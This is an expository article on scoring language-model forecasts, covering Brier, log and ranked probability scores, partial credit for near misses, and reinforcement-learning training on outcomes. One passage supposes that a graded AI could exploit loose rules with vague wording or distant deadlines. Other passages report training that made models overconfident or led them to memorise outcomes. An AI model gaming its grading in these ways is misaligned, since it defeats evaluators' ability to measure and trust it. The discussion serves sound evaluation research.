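# Partial credit for AI predictions that nearly came true or have not yet resolved

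## How predictions are scored and where credit is disputed

An AI forecast is a probability that a language model states for an event whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as a 70% chance that a named law passes by 30 June. A forecast can also spread its probability over several outcomes, values or dates. Researchers wait for the event or the deadline, look up what happened, and give the forecast a numerical score for how good it was. They use these scores to rank and train models.

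Predictions often don't resolve cleanly. A law may pass three days late, fail by one vote, or still be in committee when researchers want their results. People disagree about whether the forecast then deserves any credit, and this has started to matter more as AI forecasters have become good. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. In the summer 2026 contest on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, could not distinguish from chance. When margins are that small, how researchers score near misses and unresolved predictions could plausibly decide who comes out ahead.

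### The ways a forecast can end

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) defines forecasting a yes-or-no question as estimating P(Z = 1 | I), where I is the information available before the forecast and Z is 1 if the answer turns out to be Yes and 0 if it is No. The decision about which answer was correct is called the resolution, and whoever makes it follows criteria that the question's author wrote beforehand. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract.

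Good criteria cover near misses explicitly. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, for example, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked their models whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before 1 March 2026. Informal understandings and unilateral pauses did not count, so the answer could have been No even if something very like a ceasefire had happened.

If the law passes on 12 June, the question resolves Yes without dispute. If it passes on 3 July, the question resolves No, and the forecast is a near miss in time. If the law fails by one vote in June, the question also resolves No, but this is a different kind of near miss, because the law never passed and the forecaster's case rests on how easily it might have. A forecast can also be a near miss in value if the question sets a numerical threshold. Turtel and colleagues also asked whether the March 2026 report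 would show US consumer prices up at least 4.0% over the year, and a reading of 3.9% would have resolved the question No, just as a reading of 1% would.

How a near miss is treated depends largely on the wording of the question. If the question had asked for the date the law passes, 3 July would be three days from the forecaster's best guess. If it had asked for the number of votes in favour, the one-vote defeat would also be a near miss in value.

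If parliament has still not passed the law on 1 July, the same forecast is overdue and counts as a miss, even if the forecaster insists that the law will pass any day. The criteria included the date, so passage on 3 July would not change the result. In May the forecast was still unresolved, and the forecaster could fairly ask for more time because the deadline had not passed.

People often count late predictions as correct, sometimes with reason. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. That is a decent record for a reader who wants to know where the technology is heading, but if the criterion was "within six months", anything that arrived in month nine is still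 a miss.

Researchers probably often ask AI to predict events that end up happening after the question's deadline. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that wrote 1,499 questions about current affairs and later resolved them, 70.6% as No. They noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always No, because such institutions move slowly. The No answers therefore include both events that were never close to happening and events that were only behind schedule.

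Some questions can never be resolved, however long one waits. Metaculus labels a question "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question no longer fits them, as might happen to a question about a law if parliament folded the law's text into a different bill. It scores neither kind. When an expert working for Bosse and colleagues checked 100 of their questions by hand, three had to be annulled, all because data were missing. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimated the annulment rate at about 4% for their own questions and about 8% for Metaculus.

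### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The Brier score is the squared difference:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the law passes in time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the rule in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

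The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log score = ln p if the answer is Yes, ln(1 − p) if it is No

On the log score, higher is better and 0 is perfect. A 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 on a Yes and ln 0.3 = −1.20 on a No. The log score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 when right and loses a further 2.3 when wrong, and one who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

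| What becomes of the law | Resolution | Brier score of the 70% | Log score of the 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on 12 June | Yes | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| Passes on 3 July | No | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Falls by one vote in June | No | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Never comes to a vote | No | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Still pending in May | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| Question annulled | None | None | None |

The three Noes cost the same, and that is what critics of strict scoring object to.

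### Why the formula matters

In 1950, Brier worried that forecasters would focus more on the scoring system than on the weather, and would forecast something other than what they believed in order to score better. This is usually called hedging. A scoring rule is proper if it gives forecasters no incentive to hedge. *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two* (Ehm and Gneiting, 2012) treats scores as losses. In its notation, a forecaster who believes P and reports Q expects the loss S(P, Q), and the rule is proper if S(P, P) ≤ S(P, Q) for every Q. It is strictly proper if only the honest report, Q = P, achieves the minimum.

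For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the model believes that the law will pass with probability q, and reports p. With probability q it will score (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it will score p². So it expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report. The squared term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score, q(1 − q). *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on prediction-market questions, relies on this result. If a model believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 50% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

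Some scoring rules that look just as reasonable reward dishonest reports. If the score uses the plain distance |p − y| instead of its square, a model that believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, includes as an exercise the general result that the best report under plain distance is always 0% or 100% unless the forecaster thinks the odds are exactly even. Metaculus gives the same rule in another form, where a forecaster's score is the probability they put on the right answer, so higher is better. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, someone who says 5% averages 0.80, while someone who gives the true 17% averages 0.72. This problem matters to anyone who wants to reward closeness, because plain distance is the first formula most people would try.

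Under a proper scoring rule, accurate probabilities score best only on average. As Bosse and colleagues point out, each question yields just one of the outcomes that might have happened, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If a model gives a law a 70% chance of passing and the law fails, that is very little evidence against the model.

### What the dispute is about

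Probability forecasts already get graded credit, so rewarding doubt doesn't require a new rule. If the law fails, a forecast that gave it a 60% chance of passing gets a Brier score of 0.36, and a forecast of 95% gets 0.90 (lower is better). If the vote was expected to be close, a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 whichever way it went.

The proposals for partial credit leave the forecast probability p unchanged and alter either how the outcome y is coded or when the forecast is scored. A scorer who feels that 3 July was nearly June might set y to 0.9 instead of 0, and the 70% forecast would then score 0.04 instead of 0.49. In May there is no y yet, but if traders in a prediction market put the law's chances at 65%, a scorer could use 0.65 in its place. The forecast would then score 0.0025 while the law was still in committee.

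### Scoring to evaluate and scoring to train

An evaluation measures a model without changing it. If the scoring rule treats late events badly, the ranking suffers, but researchers can recompute it later under a better rule. The prompt may still tell the model how it will be scored. The evaluation prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives a Brier-type formula with a worked example and tells the model to maximise its score. A prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, warns that a forecast of the wrong quantity earns zero "however sound the reasoning".

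In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a prediction's score becomes the reward used to train the model. In the work of Turtel and colleagues, the model reads a question together with news from before a cutoff date and produces eight separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. A scoring rule grades all eight against the known outcome. Training then makes the lines that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands of questions, the model shifts towards whatever the rule scores highly.

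Training moves a model toward whatever the scoring rule rewards, even if that is the wrong thing. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which is common in training on mathematics and code. This reward depends on accuracy but not on the model's confidence, so it is expected to produce an overconfident model.

Turtel and colleagues found that the choice of proper scoring rule affects the model it is used to train. They trained the same 120-billion-parameter model five times on 7,076 questions, using a different proper rule as the reward each time, and tested the results on 965 new questions. All five versions beat the untrained model's Brier score of 0.186. The versions trained on the Brier and log scores performed almost equally well, at 0.1648 and 0.1653. But a rule that concentrates its weight on probabilities near 50% produced a model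 whose stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.095 on average, compared with 0.043 for the log-trained model. I would not rely on the exact order of the five, because the main comparison used one training run per rule, and when the researchers repeated the Brier and log runs, the small differences in overall accuracy depended on the random seed. All these rules give the best expected score for reporting honest probabilities, and they differ only in how steeply they penalize errors. Recoding the outcome can change which forecast earns the best expected score, and a model trained on recoded outcomes would probably shift its forecasts to match.

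Waiting for outcomes is also a bigger problem for training. Turtel and colleagues avoided the wait by using events that had already resolved and hiding later news from the model. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains agents daily on live questions and can assign the reward, the negative Brier score, only once the outcome is known. Neither method can yet reward a forecast about 2035.

### Four positions and three questions

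The strict position is that a forecast gets no credit until its question resolves, and then gets exactly the credit that the written criteria allow. *FutureWorld* trains this way. Others would give credit according to how close a forecast came to the outcome, using a formula known in advance. The ranked probability score does this for outcomes with a natural order. Advocates of provisional credit would score a forecast before its question resolves, using a stand-in for the outcome. For example, Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on the current prices of 512 markets on Polymarket, a prediction market. Some would let a judge decide afterwards whether a forecast was almost right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock heard many experts argue this about their own failed predictions.

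The last two positions rest on a complaint about luck. As Levy observes, a model that gives rolling a six its true probability of one in six will never receive the maximum reward for that prediction, and on some rolls the training will favour a model that claimed certainty. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes more broadly that a lucky guess may be correct and a well-supported forecast wrong, and discusses graders that mark a model's reasoning against a written rubric. Defenders of strict scoring can accept this and reply that luck averages out over enough questions, while the errors introduced by a biased stand-in or a lenient judge do not.

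Three questions divide these camps. The first is mathematical, and asks whether a rule that gives credit for closeness can still reward honest predictions most, since scoring by plain distance can easily fail to do so. The second is statistical, and asks how a model's average score changes when scorers leave out every question that is still open, including those where the event's date is censored, meaning it is known only to fall after the records stop. The third is how much an AI that knows it is being graded could gain by exploiting loose rules, for example by choosing vague wording or distant deadlines.

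## The case for counting only resolved outcomes

Under the strict rule, a forecast that a law will pass by 30 June counts as a miss if the law passes on 3 July. Defenders of the rule can admit that this is sometimes harsh, but they argue that leniency does more harm than it seems to, especially when the forecaster is a model in training.

Writing the criteria in advance leaves little room to dispute the score. If a scorer decides after the event whether 3 July was close enough to the deadline, the score depends partly on who the scorer is, and a model could learn to write forecasts that make a lenient ruling more likely. Under fixed criteria, the stated probability is the only part of the forecast that affects the score.

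The outcome also comes from outside the model. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with training in which one language model grades another. The grader sees only what the forecaster saw, so its biases can affect the reward. In the paper's system, a separate model looks up the outcome in later news without seeing the forecasts. It sometimes misreads the news, but the forecasts can't cause those mistakes. If it consistently misjudged one type of question, though, the forecaster would still learn to predict those misjudgements.

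The remaining argument is that resolved outcomes give an unbiased training signal. With a reward of −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is the outcome, the slope of the reward with respect to p is 2(y − p). If the event's true probability is q, then y equals q on average, so the average slope is 2(q − p), which is zero only when p = q. Each outcome pushes the forecast too far in one direction, but these errors cancel over many questions. If a stand-in for the outcome is off by a constant amount b, the average slope becomes 2(q + b − p), and the forecast settles at q + b no matter how many questions the model sees.

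Suppose a market consistently prices events with a 70% chance at 75%. The average of N outcomes typically misses the true 70% by √(0.21/N), which is 46 percentage points for one question, five for 84 questions and half a point for 10,000. Beyond about 84 comparable questions, the average outcome is typically closer to 70% than the market price is. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion from simulations, in which outcomes become better labels than market prices once there are many similar events. Some events have few comparable cases. The United States elects a president only once every four years, and each contest differs from the last.

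### How a model learns from outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and later added 100,000 that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and showed the forecasting model only news headlines from before that date.

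The model then writes four forecasts for the same question. Each forecast's reward is its negative Brier score, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's average. Training favours the reasoning behind forecasts that beat the average. This way of comparing answers comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm for language models.

As an example, take an event with a true probability of 70%, for which the model writes forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

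| Forecast | Advantage if Yes | Advantage if No | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

If the event happens, training favours the overconfident 90% forecast and slightly discourages the honest 70%. If it doesn't happen, training favours 60%. The honest forecast scores best only in the last column, so a developer needs many questions.

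Developers can get resolved outcomes without waiting by using past events, as long as the events happened after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end) and the developers hide later news from the model. For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues dated their training forecasts between July 2024 and January 2025, used only events that resolved after the model's cutoff, and tested the model on forecasts dated from February 2025. *Forecast-Dojo* extends the idea to models that do their own research. It holds 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles, and a model can search only the articles published up to the simulated forecast date.

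The pretence can fail when a misdated article gives away the answer, so for their test set Turtel and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o3, flag questions whose headlines contained information from after the forecast date. They also used the training questions only once, in chronological order, because a model trained on them again began to memorise the outcomes. Lee and colleagues point out that the newest models have the latest cutoffs, which leaves the fewest later events to train on, all from one short period. A model trained on economic questions from a boom may therefore do badly in a recession.

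### What the experiments found

Turtel and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model in their 2025 experiment, which worked only after they changed the algorithm. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example above, the four scores vary about three times as much after a No as after a Yes, so the division shrinks the rare but heavy penalty for overconfidence. This raises the average advantage of the 90% forecast to +0.38 and lowers that of the honest 70% forecast to −0.03, so the model learns to exaggerate even though the Brier score is proper.

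After standard GRPO training, the model did exaggerate, with 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90% and many exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, it described the chance as "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. When the researchers removed the division by the spread, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers mixed Chinese and English or broke off mid-word. They therefore added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations. They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward and also doesn't divide by the spread.

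Their best system combined seven forecasts from a ReMax model trained on all 110,000 questions. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, it had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for o1, then one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.062, compared with 0.093 for o1. Its Brier score was only slightly better than o1's, and the difference may partly come from combining seven forecasts. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151, much better than every model.

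The researchers also simulated bets. For each test question, the system bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to its forecast, at the last quoted price plus one cent for costs. The shares cost $433 and made a profit of $52, a return of about 12%, while o1's bets made $39. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit if its forecasts include information that the price doesn't reflect. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market put between 40% and 60%, where the system's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. A real trader might not have been able to buy at the prices used in the simulation.

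*Future-as-Label* applied the same idea to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Turtel and colleagues trained it on 5,120 automatically generated questions, using the log score as the reward without dividing by the spread. On 293 questions written by people for Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters had a Brier score of 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave only 0.239, so repeated sampling alone can't explain the gain. However, the untrained model was poor to begin with, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

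Both experiments used past events. *FutureWorld* tested whether training also works when nobody yet knows the answers. Each evening, the system gave three small models (three to eight billion parameters) 500 questions due to resolve the next day. One such question was whether Dallas's highest temperature would fall within a two-degree range. The models searched the web and submitted probabilities. The following evening, the system looked up the answers, assigned rewards and updated the models. Over eight days, accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved on a fixed set of 500 test questions.

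Even with a delay of one day, the system could not find an answer on schedule for about 36% of the questions on average, and it discarded them. This may have skewed the remaining questions towards events that get reported quickly. The models could also read betting odds online, so they may partly have learned to find other people's forecasts.

In the most elaborate of these experiments, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *ALPHABET*) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events from the *Forecast-Dojo* collection. On several dates before each event resolved, the model searched the news available by then and made a new forecast, which gave 3,965 training tasks. They scored every forecast against the eventual outcome. Scoring several forecasts against one outcome still rewards honesty, because on each date the model gets the best expected score by reporting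 what the evidence then supports.

On 230 later events, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2. Spreading probability evenly over the options scored 0.771, and market prices scored 0.498. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, so the extra dates helped even though they added no new outcomes.

### Rewards that leave the best forecast alone

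A model in training must also produce answers that a program can read, and developers usually reward it for this separately. An extra reward could tempt the model away from honest forecasting. Ye and colleagues prove that theirs doesn't change the optimum. Let F be a model's expected forecasting score and G its expected format reward, which is zero for valid answers and negative otherwise. Training maximises F + G. Assume that some version of the model achieves the best possible forecasting score, F*, and always follows the format. Then for every other version

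F + G ≤ F ≤ F*

The version that forecasts best and formats correctly already earns F*, so no other version can gain by giving up forecast quality for format. The proof covers only the result of perfect training. During training, the format reward can still alter individual updates, and a higher total reward doesn't always mean better forecasts.

This result helps show which additions a strict scorer can accept. A model can earn the full format reward whatever probability it states, but the size of a near-miss bonus depends on the stated probability, so the bonus can change which probability is best to state.

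In the earlier experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the reward could include a bonus for the quality of the explanation, as estimated by an automated scorer. The proof would extend to such a bonus only if the best forecasts could also earn it in full. A scorer that gave higher marks to confident explanations would break that condition and make the reward depend again on a judge's assessment, which strict scoring was meant to prevent.

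### The price of a single bit

A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, while a forecast may rest on dozens of searches and pages of reasoning. Xu and colleagues observe that the resolution is authoritative but reveals little about which step helped. They describe choosing between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias, since outcomes are noisy but right on average, while prices are steadier but reflect traders' errors. They also warn that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome.

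Levy measured the effect of the noise with school arithmetic. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways on problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version was rewarded for getting close to the true answer. The second was rewarded for getting close to the result of a weighted coin flip, so a problem with the answer 70 counted as 100 seven times in ten and as 0 otherwise. The third was rewarded only for using the correct format. After 512 examples, the version trained on true answers solved 75% of the problems on average, and the format-only version solved 67.5%. The coin-flip version solved about 65%, so the noisy feedback was slightly worse than no feedback on the answers. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real forecasting questions, they ended up answering 50% every time.

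Defenders of strict scoring can reasonably reply that five hundred examples are very few for a signal that works by averaging. *FutureWorld* had roughly five times as many questions after discarding unanswered ones, *ALPHABET* had almost eight times as many dated tasks, *Future-as-Label* had ten times as many questions, and the 2025 experiment had up to 200 times as many. Levy thought that models could probably learn from outcomes, but far more slowly than from true probabilities. In October 2026 he added a note saying that he had left GRPO's division by the spread in place, and that this weakened his outcome-based results.

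The complaint that outcomes don't show which step helped is harder to dismiss. Ye and colleagues separated searching from forecasting by giving fixed sets of articles to models that could not search. Articles found by the trained model improved other models' Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016 over articles found by the untrained one. When both models read the same articles, the trained one's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Outcome training therefore improved searching, but most of the measured gain came from turning evidence into probabilities.

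### The drift towards certainty

Lee and colleagues raise a different objection. If a model trains long enough on outcomes coded 0 or 1, its forecasts may approach 0% and 100%, which suggests that they no longer reflect the strength of the evidence. The researchers propose remedies such as stopping training early.

Those who would count only resolved outcomes reply that much of this drift comes from the algorithm, and the evidence mostly supports them. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance events, using the log score as the reward. GRPO made the models highly overconfident, while PPO and RLOO left them well calibrated. Bereket and Leskovec traced the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

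Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two answers. With very large groups of forecasts, the division has the same effect as replacing each outcome's true probability q(k) by a quantity proportional to

q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

Here σ(k) is how much the scores of the model's forecasts vary when outcome k occurs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Outcomes for which the scores vary little get more weight. In the four-forecast example, this moves the best report from 70% to about 87%. With other numbers, the distortion can flatten a forecast instead of sharpening it.

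They then trained their model with and without the division. The final Brier score over all forecasts was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, though part of that gap came from unusable answers. Among the forecasts that both versions completed properly, the version trained without the division still had significantly better Brier scores. The two versions picked the right answer about equally often on these forecasts, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

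A model can also become certain by memorising past outcomes, and removing the division doesn't prevent that. Using each event only once, as the 2025 experiment did, reduces this risk but also limits how much a developer can learn from a small collection of events.

### Questions that resolve years later

None of these experiments reports a test of forecasts more than a few months ahead. *FutureWorld* asked about the next day. *Future-as-Label* used horizons from days to several weeks. The 2025 experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model does not break down its results by horizon, and its example questions concern a day's temperature, a football match and a product launch on a named date. In *ALPHABET*, the median forecast looked eight days ahead in training and six days ahead in the *Forecast-Dojo* test. The test events all opened and closed within three months, so no test forecast could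 look further ahead.

Strict scorers can hope that what a model learns on short questions carries over to long ones, because both require using base rates, knowing how slowly institutions move and avoiding overconfidence. A little evidence supports this. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates rather than one improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead and by 0.017 for those made within three days. But two weeks is far shorter than ten years, and a habit that often helps over short periods, such as predicting that nothing much will change, could mislead over a decade.

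Past events don't solve this problem either. To train on ten-year questions with known answers, a developer would need a model whose knowledge stopped ten years ago, and such a model would have far less text to learn from. Lee and colleagues suggest using older events that models remember poorly, which might extend the usable period. Others propose recursive forecasting, which uses a later forecast in place of the missing outcome. A strict scorer would first want that method checked against real outcomes, and at long horizons the check takes as many years as waiting for the outcomes themselves.

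The strict side therefore has a defensible answer for a forecast about 2035, but it requires a long wait. The developer records the forecast now, scores it in 2035, and trains the model on something else until then.

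## The case for scoring how close a forecast came

If a question's deadline is 30 June, strict scorers give a forecast the same score whether the law passes on 3 July or never. People who want closeness to count can accept criteria written in advance and still object that such a question is too crude. Suppose inflation comes in at 3.0%, and one model gave 3.1% a probability of 100% while another gave 9% a probability of 100%. A central bank would have done well to plan around the first forecast, but planning around the second would have been a serious mistake. Yet if the possible answers are tenths of a percentage point, both models gave 3.0% a probability of zero. Both get the worst possible Brier score and a log score of minus infinity, so neither score reflects the difference that matters most to the bank.

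The same thing happens with only three ordered categories. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, notes that if the third category occurs, a forecaster who was certain of the second scores no better than one who was certain of the first.

Under the proposed remedy, both sides do more work before the event. The forecaster states a probability for every possible value, and the scorer fixes the scale and the formula, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether a forecast was close enough.

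### Adding up the thresholds

The standard formula is the ranked probability score (RPS), which Epstein introduced in 1969. Divide the possible outcomes into K ordered bins. For each bin k, let Z(k) be the probability that the forecaster gave to that bin and all the bins below it. Let O(k) be 1 if the outcome fell in bin k or lower, and 0 if it fell higher. Then

RPS = (Z(1) − O(1))² + (Z(2) − O(2))² + … + (Z(K−1) − O(K−1))²

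Lower scores are better. The last bin adds nothing to the sum because the outcome always falls in it or below it. Each remaining term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as whether inflation will be 3% or less. Scorers often divide the sum by K − 1 so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

In *A Market for Trading Forecasts*, Raja, Pinson and colleagues (2022) give an example in which three forecasters assign probabilities to five equal bands of a wind farm's possible output. All three give 60% to the third band, where the actual output falls, but they spread the other 40% differently. Raja and colleagues compare the RPS with the quadratic score, which is twice the probability given to the actual outcome minus the sum of all the squared probabilities. The quadratic score is the Brier score for several categories, reversed so that higher is better. They also reverse the RPS, by subtracting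 it from 1.

| Forecast for the five bands | Quadratic score | 1 − normalised RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.975 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The quadratic score for the first forecast is 2(0.6) − (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.04) = 0.76. The last forecast has the same numbers in a different order, so it also scores 0.76, even though its remaining 40% is on the two bands furthest from the truth.

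The RPS scores them differently. The first forecast's running totals are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and a perfect forecast's would be 0, 0, 1 and 1. The first forecast is off by 0.2 at two thresholds, so its squared errors add up to 0.08, or 0.02 after dividing by four. The last forecast's totals are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, so it is off by 0.2 at all four thresholds and its penalty is twice as large, at 0.04.

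The two rules also rank different forecasts first. The quadratic score gives the best score to the middle one, which spreads its 40% thinly and so avoids the penalty for large probabilities on wrong bands. Under the RPS, the best forecast is the one that kept its spare probability next to the correct band.

### What counts as closer

"Closer" needs a definition that works for whole distributions. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013), in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, use one that Staël von Holstein proposed in 1970. Suppose that bin j occurs. A forecast with running totals Z′ is more distant from j than a different forecast with totals Z if

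Z′(k) ≥ Z(k) for every k below j, and Z′(k) ≤ Z(k) for every k from j upwards

In other words, someone could turn the more distant forecast into the closer one just by moving probability towards the bin that occurred. A scoring rule is sensitive to distance if it always gives the closer forecast the better score. The RPS passes this test. The quadratic score fails it in the wind farm example, where it rates the middle forecast higher than the first even though the middle forecast is more distant by this definition.

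The definition does not rank every pair of forecasts. If the third band occurs, it does not determine whether certainty in the second band was closer than certainty in the fifth, because one forecast was too low and the other too high. The RPS ranks such pairs by counting the thresholds each forecast got wrong, which is one for the second band and two for the fifth. The penalty for each miss therefore depends on the choice of bins, which the scorer has to make before seeing any forecasts. Splitting the second band into ten narrower ones could make misses on the low side look much worse.

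### Why honesty still gives the best expected score

The RPS inherits its honesty from the Brier score. It is a sum of Brier scores, so if Q(k) is what the forecaster really believes about threshold k, the expected total is

Σ [(Z(k) − Q(k))² + Q(k)(1 − Q(k))]

Only the squared parts depend on the report. An honest report makes them all zero, and no other report can, because the running totals determine the probability of each bin. The RPS is therefore strictly proper.

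The proof also works for proper rules other than the Brier score. According to scoringrules, a scorer can apply any proper rule for yes-or-no questions at every threshold and add up the results, and can give some thresholds more weight. *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* constructs families of strictly proper rules that respect the order of outcomes.

Closeness isn't always valuable, and choosing the weights helps to account for that. A pension fund whose payments rise only if inflation reaches 4.0% doesn't care whether it was 3.9% or 1%. For this fund, the scorer can put most of the weight on the 4.0% threshold. With all the weight there, the score becomes the Brier score for the original yes-or-no question. Scoring only that question is therefore also a choice of weights, and it suits the pension fund much better than it suits the central bank.

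The choice of scoring rule matters even with plenty of data. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that a perfect forecaster ranks first under every proper rule in the long run, but that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how many questions they answer.

### From bins to a continuous scale

Inflation, votes and dates can take so many values that bins become arbitrary. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does without them by adding up the Brier score at every possible threshold x:

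CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or less, y is the actual value, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is x or less and 0 otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel call this rule the most popular in meteorology for quantities of this kind, and Xu and colleagues list it as an option for language models that forecast numbers.

An equivalent formula makes it easier to see what the score rewards:

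CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the truth. The second is half the average distance between the two draws, and subtracting it reduces the penalty for a forecast that spread its probability over different values. If inflation was 3.0%, a model that put all its probability on 3.1% scores 0.1, and one that put it all on 9% scores 6. A model that put half its probability on 2% and half on 4% is always one point from the truth, but it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

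The second term encourages a forecaster to report the distribution it believes. Without it, the forecaster would get the best expected score by putting all the probability on the median of its believed distribution, much as scoring a yes-or-no question by plain distance encourages it to answer 0% or 100%.

The CRPS is measured in the question's units, so an error about a budget in millions would outweigh an error about inflation. Scorers therefore have to rescale it before averaging across questions. *LEAP* (2026), which tests a method for producing forecasts with language models, divides each CRPS by the size of a value attached to the question, or by 1 if that value is smaller, and caps the result at 1. If a scorer divides by the outcome itself, errors are penalized less when the outcome is large, and the score is no longer proper. A model that assigned equal probability to 10 and 20 would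 then have an expected penalty of about 0.19 if it reported those probabilities, but about 0.17 if it reported two-thirds for 10 and one-third for 20. A divisor fixed before the forecast, such as the range of plausible answers, avoids this problem.

### What a month late is worth

The same rule works for dates. Instead of asking whether the law will pass by 30 June, the question asks in which month it will pass, with bins for May, June, July, August, and September or later, where the last bin includes never. Take three models. The first gives these bins 10%, 60%, 20%, 10% and 0%. The second gives them 10%, 60%, 0%, 0% and 30%, so it thinks that a law which misses June will be stuck for a long time. The third is certain of June. Their normalised RPS, where lower is better, depends on what happens:

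| Forecast | Passes in June | Passes in July | September or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably June, otherwise soon after | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Probably June, otherwise much later | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Certainly June | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

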